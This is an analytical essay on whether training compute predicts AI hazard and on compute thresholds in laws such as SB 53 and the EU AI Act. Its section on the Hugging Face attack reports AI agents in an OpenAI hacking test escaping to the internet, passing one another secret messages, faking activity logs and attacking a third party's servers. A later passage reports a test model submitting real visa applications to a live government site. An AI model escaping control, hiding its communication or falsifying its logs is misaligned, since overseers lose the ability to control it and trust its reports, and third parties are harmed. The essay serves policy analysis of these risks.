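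Mertens and colleagues also report that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. This figure is a share of a model's score, not a correlation among frontier models. They used the equation to divide the scores of two models among their causes. The models were Llama 2 70B, the best-scoring model at the start of their period, and GPT-4.5, the best at the end. Between the two, estimated compute rose about 5,000-fold and the score rose from 30 to 85 per cent. The increase in compute was more than enough to account for the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicted for a model of its size. This is good evidence that compute drove the improvement in the best models between 2023 and 2025, but it doesn't show that compute can rank the leading models of a single year.

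Compute may be a rather poor guide to differences among the larger models. When the 122 models from major developers were split at the median level of compute, b, the rise in the log-odds of a model's score for each tenfold increase in compute, was 1.10 for the smaller models and 0.47 for the larger ones. Ten times as much compute would therefore raise a score of 50 per cent to 75 per cent among the smaller models, but only to 61 per cent among the larger ones. Extra compute may achieve less in larger models. But errors in the compute figures would also flatten the measured slope, and the least reliable figures are outside estimates for large closed models. The overall results were similar without the 16 models that relied on such estimates.

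Some developers get far more from their compute than others. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. Part of this difference may come from compute that wasn't counted, because Mertens and colleagues treat the use of a teacher model as a technique and count only the compute used to train the student model.

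Even after the researchers allowed for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency did as well as one at the 10th percentile would with 41 times the compute. On a mathematics test, the less efficient model would have needed 186 times the compute. They suspect that some companies had concentrated on mathematics. A company could also concentrate on virology or hacking, so compute may predict a particular hazardous skill less well than it predicts a score on a broad exam.

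The study covered only language models, and it left out reasoning models because the data didn't include the compute they use while reasoning. It therefore supports a link between compute and general ability, with a lot of scatter, but doesn't settle whether compute is linked to hazard.

### Compute and hazardous knowledge

An older study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to a direct test, though it mainly examined whether popular AI safety benchmarks measure safety or just general ability. One of those benchmarks was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice exam on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

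The researchers compared 26 chat models and had compute figures for 21 of them. They combined each model's results on a dozen ordinary benchmarks into one number for general ability, then calculated rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models. They scored WMDP so that fewer correct answers counted as safer, which made their published correlations negative. The table reverses the signs, so a positive number means that more capable or more heavily trained models answered more questions correctly. The last column is a rough calculation that treats the 21 models as independent.

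| WMDP subject | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute | Approximate 95% range for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.79 to 0.96 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.62 to 0.93 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.68 to 0.94 |

The true ranges are wider because several models came from the same families, but the correlations are still strong and hard to reconcile with the claim that size is unrelated to hazard. The sample was fairly broad for its time, ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B.

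But it included only general-purpose chat models and no genome models, and presumably none of the chat models had been trained on restricted pathogen data. It therefore tests the part of the argument that careful critics tend to concede and leaves out the small specialised models they worry about.

Ren and colleagues also measured how well the models resisted jailbreaks. On three sets of attacks, the correlation between compute and resistance was between −0.09 and −0.23. The models with more compute knew more about weapons and were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak, so better safeguards did not offset their extra knowledge. This may not hold in 2026, when developers put much more work into protecting their most capable models, as OpenAI did with Astra.

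WMDP is a weaker measure of hazard than its name suggests, because some of its answers can be guessed from the options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent on the biology section, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Three capable models that saw only the answer options scored between 50 and 55 per cent. Some of the correlation with compute could therefore come from bigger models being better at guessing. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly and used the other 868 in their own experiment.

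### Changing the data but not the compute

A survey of existing models can't easily separate the effects of compute and training content, because a bigger training run usually covers more text, including more text about pathogens. O'Brien's team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, separated them by experiment.

The researchers trained a series of language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly $43,000 of H100 time at $2.74 an hour. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers first removed documents about biological threats. The strong filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which came to about 8 per cent of the main training documents. A weaker version ran those documents through a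 small classifier and restored the harmless ones. The filtered models were trained twice on a little of the remaining text to keep the total amount of training the same.

The team tested the models on the 868 harder questions. It also gave them a version of the exam in which they had to judge how likely each answer was without seeing the other options, which makes guessing by elimination much harder. Random guessing would get 25 per cent on either version.

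| Training data | Threat questions, multiple choice | Threat questions, options judged separately | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Strong filter, then the weaker one for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filters barely changed the models' general ability, but they removed nearly all of the models' advantage over guessing when the models had to judge each option separately. On the multiple-choice version, the filters removed about half of that advantage, and what remained may be partly skill at eliminating wrong answers.

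All the models in the table had the same design and training compute, so compute can't explain any difference between them. This comparison is the cleanest available evidence for the critics' claim that danger depends on what a model learns.

This doesn't show that compute is unimportant. The team also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger model trained on far more text. It scored 65 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, about 21 points above the unfiltered model, and 46 per cent on the other version, about 10 points above. Filtering had lowered scores by 8 to 9 points on the multiple-choice questions and by 10 to 12 points on the other version. On this evidence, a great deal of extra training matters at least as much as removing the relevant text, though Llama was also better tuned.

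A later experiment measured the effect of data in units of compute. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes models trained on text with medical material removed token by token. At 1.8 billion parameters, a filtered model needed about 7,000 times as much compute to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. That difference is worth 3.8 points in the toy scoring rule, close to the invented four-point bonus for sensitive data.

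The resemblance is partly a coincidence, because the figure measures how much worse a model performs when its training data lacks almost everything about a field. A general model has already been trained on the published literature, so adding restricted data would probably improve its performance by much less than 3.8 points. But filtering also had a bigger effect on larger models in the experiment. This fits the Evo 2 results, which suggested that relevant data helps more when a model is trained with more compute.

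O'Brien's team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats. The models still resisted this training far longer than models protected by methods applied after training. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost around $100 at H100 prices. Making the WMDP datasets and exam questions had cost more than $200,000. If an attacker had to gather similar material, the data would cost about 2,000 times as much as the computing time, which strengthens the case for controlling the data.

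The filtered models still did well when the researchers gave them a passage that contained the answer, which is a clear weakness of filtering. Hooker was therefore right that a user can supply dangerous content after training, although the test used published abstracts and fairly easy questions. Fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage defeated every defence the team tried.

The experiment was also narrow. The models were far weaker than frontier systems, and the exam tested factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out an attack. O'Brien's team suspects that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, but not for tendencies, such as writing abusive text. The experiment doesn't show whether filtering would work for hacking skills.

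### From exam scores to laboratory work

All of this evidence about hazard comes from exams, and a model that passes an exam may not be much help with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomised trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with their safety classifiers switched off.

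The participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

So few participants finished the core sequence that the trial provides almost no evidence on whether AI helps people finish it. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

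The rest of the data suggests a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis designed after seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, which includes the possibility that AI had no effect.

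Leading models helped little, even though they were already beating experts on some biology exams at the time. This may be partly because novices don't know what to ask or don't notice when an answer is wrong. The models also often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents in the cloning task. Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

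The trial didn't include small models, so it can't measure the correlation between compute and danger, but it does limit how steep the relation could have been for this kind of user. If the best models of mid-2025 made a typical task at most 2.6 times as easy as it was without a model, a large model can't have been much more than 2.6 times as helpful as a small one, unless the small one made the task harder. Exam scores differ enormously across the same range of models. Compute could therefore predict WMDP scores very well and still be of little use for predicting how many novices would succeed.

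There are good reasons not to apply this result to 2026. Models have improved a great deal since the trial, people have had more practice with them, and an expert could probably get more out of either a chatbot or a specialised tool. Small gains can also compound over a long project. If a model made each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be more than five times as likely to succeed, although the estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.3 times.

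### Why frontier models may show almost no link

A test of the twenty leading models of one year would probably find hardly any relation between compute and hazard, even if the overall relation is strong, because compute varies little among those models. Statisticians call this problem range restriction, and it means that such a result would not prove that compute is a bad proxy.

Take an invented case in which hazard rises by one point for every tenfold increase in compute, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. If log-compute has a standard deviation of s, the correlation between log-compute and hazard is

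s / √(s² + 0.25)

The table gives the result for three values of s. The last column assumes that outsiders have to estimate compute and are typically wrong by a factor of two.

| Standard deviation of log-compute | About two-thirds of models lie within | Correlation with exact compute | Correlation with estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A factor of 10 of the typical model | 0.89 | 0.86 |
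| 0.5 | A factor of 3.2 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | A factor of 1.6 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

The relation between compute and hazard is the same in every row, and only the choice of models differs. Bad estimates lower the correlation only slightly in a wide sample but nearly halve it in the narrow one.

These invented numbers are fairly close to real ones. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.95 in log-compute if it follows a bell curve. The 41-fold gap in efficiency implies random variation of about 0.63, not counting differences between developers. With that much variation, the correlation in the narrow sample would be about 0.3 even if compute were known exactly.

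A small sample also makes a correlation hard to detect. If the true correlation is 0.37, a study of twenty models would find a statistically significant link only about a third of the time. A reliable test would need about 55 models, which may be more than the world's leading developers release in a year.

Selecting models by how hazardous they are also weakens the correlation. Keeping only the most hazardous 5 per cent of the widest sample would lower it from 0.89 to about 0.60. Testing small models only when someone already suspects they are dangerous makes the average small model look more dangerous than it is.

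Leading models span a narrow range of training compute, so a weak correlation between compute and danger among them isn't good evidence against a strong correlation across all models. But this doesn't make compute any more useful for comparing leading models. A regulator who wants to know which of two needs more protection still has to test both.

### Observations that would help settle it

The most useful new evidence would come from small models, since both sides already expect large general ones to be capable. A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues could compare a large model, a small model trained on relevant data, and no model. It would have to be much bigger, with about 350 people in each group, or more than 1,000 altogether, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6 to 12 per cent. Easier tasks or experienced participants would reduce the number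 needed.

Records of real incidents would avoid the problems with tests. But a popular model will appear in more incidents because more people use it, so researchers would have to compare rates per user. They would also have to know which safeguards were in place and how much compute was used to train each model.

The table lists what each side should expect. The second column is for people who think compute is a good first filter, and the third is for people who think the content of training matters so much that the filter will miss the most dangerous models.

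| Observation | Expected if compute is a good filter | Expected if content matters more | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard tests across levels of compute, including specialised models | Hazard rises at each level, and very few small models match the largest | Some small models trained on sensitive data match or beat the largest | Strong correlations among 21 chat models in 2024, with no specialised models in the sample |
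| Removing hazardous data at fixed compute | Hazard falls somewhat, and a larger filtered model soon makes up the loss | Hazard falls sharply, and extra compute recovers little | Knowledge of biological threats fell to about the level of guessing on one test. In medicine, a filtered model needed about 7,000 times the compute to catch up |
| Uplift trials with small models | Small models help people much less than large ones | A small model with the right data helps some users as much as a large one | The trial of 153 novices used only leading models and found at most a modest benefit |
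| Incident records that state training compute | The worst incidents per user mostly involve models trained with the most compute | A large share of the worst harm comes from models far below the legal thresholds | Developers of closed frontier models don't publish the totals that a comparison would need |

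## Training compute as a legal trigger

Lawmakers who set a compute threshold are relying on the claim that compute is a good first filter, not that it measures danger accurately.

### What a filter catches and misses

Take again the invented case of a thousand models, ten of them dangerous, with twenty above the compute line.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the line | 8 | 12 | 20 |
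| Below the line | 2 | 978 | 980 |

The filter catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models, and 40 per cent of the models it flags are dangerous. A regulator who picked twenty models at random would usually find no dangerous ones.

Suppose that a thorough evaluation costs $1 million. Examining the twenty flagged models would cost $20 million, or $2.5 million for each dangerous model found. Examining the other 980 would cost $980 million and find two dangerous models, or $490 million for each. A regulator who knew that two of the unflagged models were dangerous might still reasonably choose not to search for them, unless each was likely to do more than $490 million of harm.

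A model that could help start a pandemic would easily pass that test. If each of the eight caught models has an expected harm of 1, and each missed model has an expected harm of w, the filter catches 8 / (8 + 2w) of the total harm:

| Harm from each missed model, compared with each caught one | Share of all expected harm caught |
|---|---|
| The same | 80% |
| 4 times as much | 50% |
| 10 times as much | 29% |
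| 100 times as much | 4% |

The filter catches eight out of ten models in every row. Someone who thinks it is useless has to argue that one of the lower rows is correct, which requires evidence about how much harm small models can do.

Requiring developers to publish a report and pay for some tests when a model crosses the threshold would cost the developers of the twelve harmless models a little money, but a ban on release would deprive the public of twelve useful products.

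Developers may also reduce training compute to stay below a threshold. Suppose a developer had planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and cut it to 9.9 × 10^25 to avoid a threshold of 10^26. Under the corrected scaling formula, the part of the loss that training can remove would rise by about 3.5 per cent, from 0.060 to 0.062. Heim and Koessler are right that cutting compute weakens a model, but near the threshold the difference would be too small to matter to a regulator.

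### The main thresholds in law

| Rule | Compute line | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked in January 2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Telling the federal government about the model and the results of its safety tests |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
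| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publishing a report on each new model and reporting critical safety incidents, plus a public plan for catastrophic risks if the developer is large |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Similar duties to publish a safety plan and report incidents |

The 2023 order also set a much lower compute threshold for biological models. New York's March 2026 amendments changed the monetary tests but left the compute threshold at 10^26. The California and New York laws, and a similar one in Illinois, do not ban models for being large. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

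Exceeding the European compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The company can argue that its model doesn't, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users. European law can therefore correct both kinds of mistake in the hypothetical case, although the Commission has to know that a small model is dangerous before it can act. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation.

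According to an analysis by the California Assembly, an earlier version of California's SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, and also excluded models below the compute threshold. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates every year, taking account of technical developments and international standards, according to the signing announcement by the Governor of California (2025). The legislature has to pass a new law for those updates to take effect.

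That could be slow compared with the technology. The department's first report is due in 2027, so a revised threshold could hardly take effect before January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed the law. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train when he signed would take about 8 × 10^24 FLOP by then. If it falls by a factor of six each year, it would take less than 2 × 10^24.

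Legislators knew that the compute threshold would miss some risks. The law includes their finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). DeepSeek's latest models may already have exposed a gap when the law passed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that they fell below 10^26 FLOP, although the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in tests that they were far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Weak safeguards are part of what makes a model dangerous, even if they don't make it catastrophic, and a FLOP count doesn't measure them.

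### How many models will cross the lines

According to the Carnegie Endowment, outside analysts thought in October 2025 that only a few models had used more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028 (90 per cent ranges), with more models added each year than the year before.

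So a threshold that selected a handful of exceptional models in 2025 could cover a hundred or more three years later, many of them ordinary products by then. The share of flagged models that were dangerous would probably fall, and regulators would need more staff to examine them. The forecast may be too high for the 10^26 threshold, because it depends on developers continuing to scale up training, and Anthropic has since said that most of its 2026 models used less than that.

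Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. Only about 14 to 16 new models a year would meet it. That makes the workload predictable, but the threshold would rise as the largest runs grew. A model that deserved attention in 2026 could fall below it in 2028 without becoming any safer, so a relative threshold suits a law about new capabilities better than a law about known ones.

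A long list is less of a problem if the aim is to collect information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of California's main decisions, and describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy. Reports on harmless models add to that evidence, because a regulator has to compare them with dangerous models to learn what distinguishes the two.

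### The attack on Hugging Face

A frontier model can cause an incident that its developer doesn't have to report, as the best-known AI incident of 2026 showed. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that it meant to keep off the internet. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents exploited a software flaw to get online, left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers to get information that would help them with the test.

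The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities, and that nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He could have meant the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which determines whether a model counts as a frontier model, or the severity an event must reach before it counts as a critical safety incident under the law.

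The law defines an incident narrowly. The left-hand column below draws on National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Whether the attack fits |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's parameters that leads to death or injury | No reported deaths or injuries |
| Loss of control that leads to death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but with no reported deaths or injuries |
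| Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means something on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | No reported harm on that scale |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls | Arguable |

The last row is the hardest to decide, because the agents did fake some of their logs. But the law doesn't count deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and other deception counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was testing for hacking rather than deception, so a lawyer could argue the exclusion didn't apply. Snow's office must have disagreed or thought the risk wasn't great enough.

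The compute threshold might also have excluded the attack. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models that are not frontier models, according to the text on CounselStack. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. If she meant the compute threshold, her remark conflicts with the analysts' estimate that OpenAI and xAI had already crossed it. Even if she was right about 2025, the attack involved models from 2026.

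The rest of the evidence points to the definition of a reportable incident. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", a statement about the type of event, not the size of the model. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI then asked the state to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could compromise a third party's confidential information. That amendment would not address the attack if OpenAI's models were too small to count as frontier models.

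State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. SB 1047 also set a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so he presumably thinks the models exceeded it.

Newsom's response also focused on the definition. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September he asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The Government Operations Agency, working with the emergency office and outside experts, prepared the agencies' answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the November report recommends expanding incident reporting and cutting the usual deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. CalMatters lists about ten other recommendations, none of which would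 change the compute threshold.

The narrow definition is therefore the better explanation. It was enough to exclude the attack regardless of how much compute the models had used, and it is what the state proposes to fix. Only OpenAI has the FLOP totals needed to tell whether the compute threshold would also have excluded the attack.

The 10^26 FLOP threshold could still affect whether future incidents must be reported. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that Anthropic disclosed an incident in October 2026 in which a model it was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. If California widened its definition of a reportable incident but kept the threshold, the law would still not require reports about most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

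Incident-reporting rules need a compute threshold less than testing rules do. Tests are expensive, so a regulator has to choose which models to test, but an incident itself draws attention to the model involved. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of serious cases. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the Hugging Face attack, but they could look at only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards.

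GovAI notes that OpenAI notified the European authorities of the attack. Europe has both a lower compute threshold and a different reporting rule, so the notification doesn't show which difference mattered. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned an official to design a process for doing so. Hoefer mentions no minimum amount of compute in describing that demand.

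The Californian recommendations are not binding and need legislation to take effect, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would give compute a new role by requiring developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development and allowing the state to limit that work. Unlike a threshold for trained models, this would measure an activity inside a company, which could be risky even if every model involved had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training.

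### A lower line for large developers

Anthropic has proposed covering large developers' models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, objects that this lower threshold would burden smaller firms.

His objection would be strong against a 10^25 threshold that applied to everyone. A training run of that size costs about $19 million at $2.74 per chip-hour, which many start-ups with good investors could raise. If compliance cost $2 million a year, as in the earlier illustration, it would add more than a tenth to that cost.

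But the proposal has two conditions, training compute and developer size, and a start-up would meet only the first. If "large" means what it does in SB 53, a company with revenue below $500 million could train a model with 10^25 FLOP and have no new duties. The proposal could still burden some smaller firms indirectly. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, so a small laboratory that belonged to a big company would count as large. A growing company would also have to prepare for the duties before its revenue reached the threshold, and large developers might pass their costs on to customers. These burdens are much smaller than those created by a compute threshold that applied to every developer.

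Sacks's argument would be stronger if lawmakers were likely to remove the revenue condition later. They have changed the financial tests in these laws several times, but in California and New York the changes have mostly spared smaller companies, so there is little recent evidence that they will remove it.

The proposal would affect Anthropic itself, since many of its 2026 models probably fall between the two thresholds and SB 53 doesn't require it to publish anything about them. That makes the proposal more credible than the arguments of companies that wanted looser rules for themselves. But Anthropic could also benefit, because it already publishes risk reports and complying would be more expensive for a competitor that doesn't.

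A lower compute threshold would catch more dangerous models but cost more. In the invented case, suppose that lowering it tenfold flagged 100 models instead of 20, and that one of the 80 extra models was dangerous. The threshold would then catch nine of the ten dangerous models, but only 9 per cent of the flagged models would be dangerous. Finding the one additional dangerous model would cost $80 million in extra evaluations, which is still far less than the cost of evaluating all 980 models below the original threshold.

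The gain from lowering the threshold would also be temporary. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets 25 months of progress.

### Testing what models can do

Capability thresholds would avoid some of these problems. A regulator sets a level of tested ability, such as breaking into a well-protected network, and applies the rule to any model that reaches it, however much compute was used to train it. A June 2026 US executive order uses this approach for cyber attacks, with a classified benchmark.

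If a test is secret, developers can't easily train a model on the answers, which was OpenAI's worry about the public exploit test that Astra completed. Secrecy also keeps attackers from getting a list of useful exercises. But independent researchers can't check whether a secret test measures anything important, and a developer would find it harder to predict whether a model will reach the threshold and to contest the result if it does.

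Tests also produce errors, which matter more when dangerous models are rare. Suppose a test identifies 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. The table shows the results if a regulator tests all thousand models, or only the twenty above the compute threshold.

| Models tested | Dangerous models found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
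| All 1,000 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| The 20 above the line | 7.2 | 0.6 | 92% |

The fractions are averages. The test is equally accurate in both rows, but a larger share of its alarms are correct in the second because the compute filter has already removed most of the harmless models. So a compute threshold and a capability test work better together than either does alone, although together they miss the two dangerous models below the compute threshold.

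A test can also miss an ability because the tester didn't try hard enough to draw it out. A smaller token budget, for example, would have made Claude Mythos Preview look weaker in the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. A capability threshold therefore has to specify how much inference compute the model gets, which tools it can use, and whether its safeguards are on.

Whoever runs the tests must also be honest. Jackson reported that California's experts argued in 2025 for mandatory third-party evaluations, partly because developers don't always volunteer information about their data and safety testing. But an auditor who depends on developers for work may go easy on them. Rif Saurous, who works for the auditing non-profit METR, told a California senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The November report recommends licensing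 auditors and suggests that state officials could assign them to companies instead of letting companies choose.

Random Lengths News reports that the recommended testing would continue through training, development and release. If the testing worked, the exact compute threshold would matter less, because a developer's obligations would depend on the test results. California would still need a rule for choosing which companies to audit.

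### Estimating risk directly

The most direct trigger would be an estimate of the danger itself. A regulator could calculate it from the four factors in the crude formula: attempts at misuse, failures of safeguards, uplift and harm. This estimate would account for Astra's safeguards, the viruses left out of Evo 2's training data and the expert users of narrow tools, none of which a FLOP count includes.

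Expected harm is difficult to estimate precisely. Suppose each of the four factors is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, which would be good precision for a question like how many people want to start an epidemic. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of nine. An estimate of $500 million in expected harm would then be compatible with anything from about $56 million to $4.5 billion. A developer and a regulator could both make reasonable assumptions and still reach estimates on opposite sides of a $1 billion legal threshold.

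Risk estimates work better as something developers must produce and defend. SB 53 already uses them this way by requiring large frontier developers to send California's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. According to Diario TI, these risks include a model getting around oversight during internal use. If OpenAI's models were above the compute line, the law thus required it to assess the general kind of risk that led to the Hugging Face attack. The law did not require OpenAI to report the attack when it happened.

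### What a regulator can know before training

Heim and Koessler point out that a developer knows a model's training compute before the run but can test the model only afterwards. Defenders of compute thresholds can use this point against both alternatives. Experts who estimated the model's risk before training would have to guess at its abilities, and compute would be one of the main inputs to that guess.

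The difference in timing can be fairly large. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 50,000 H100s takes about 58 days, not counting the months of preparation. A regulator who learned of the plan could ask the developer to secure its computers against theft and prepare its tests before there were any model weights to steal. SB 53 uses this lead time by covering anyone who has started or finished training a frontier model.

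The Hugging Face attack makes the reply more persuasive. The agents attacked during an internal evaluation, and one of the models was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. A capability threshold that applied at release would have come too late for the attack and would never have covered the prototype. In this case the testing itself was dangerous, so the precautions had to be in place before anyone knew the results.

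But advance knowledge of compute has limits. A company may decide halfway through a project to add a lot of reinforcement learning, which can push the total over a threshold that the original plan stayed under. Fine-tuning an existing model can add a hazardous skill with almost no new compute, so a regulator may see nothing unusual in the plan. Developers can also test partly trained models, which gives some warning of their abilities before training ends.

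Before training, a developer knows what data it plans to use as well as how much compute. A rule about sensitive data could therefore apply as early as one about compute, although outsiders would usually find it harder to check.
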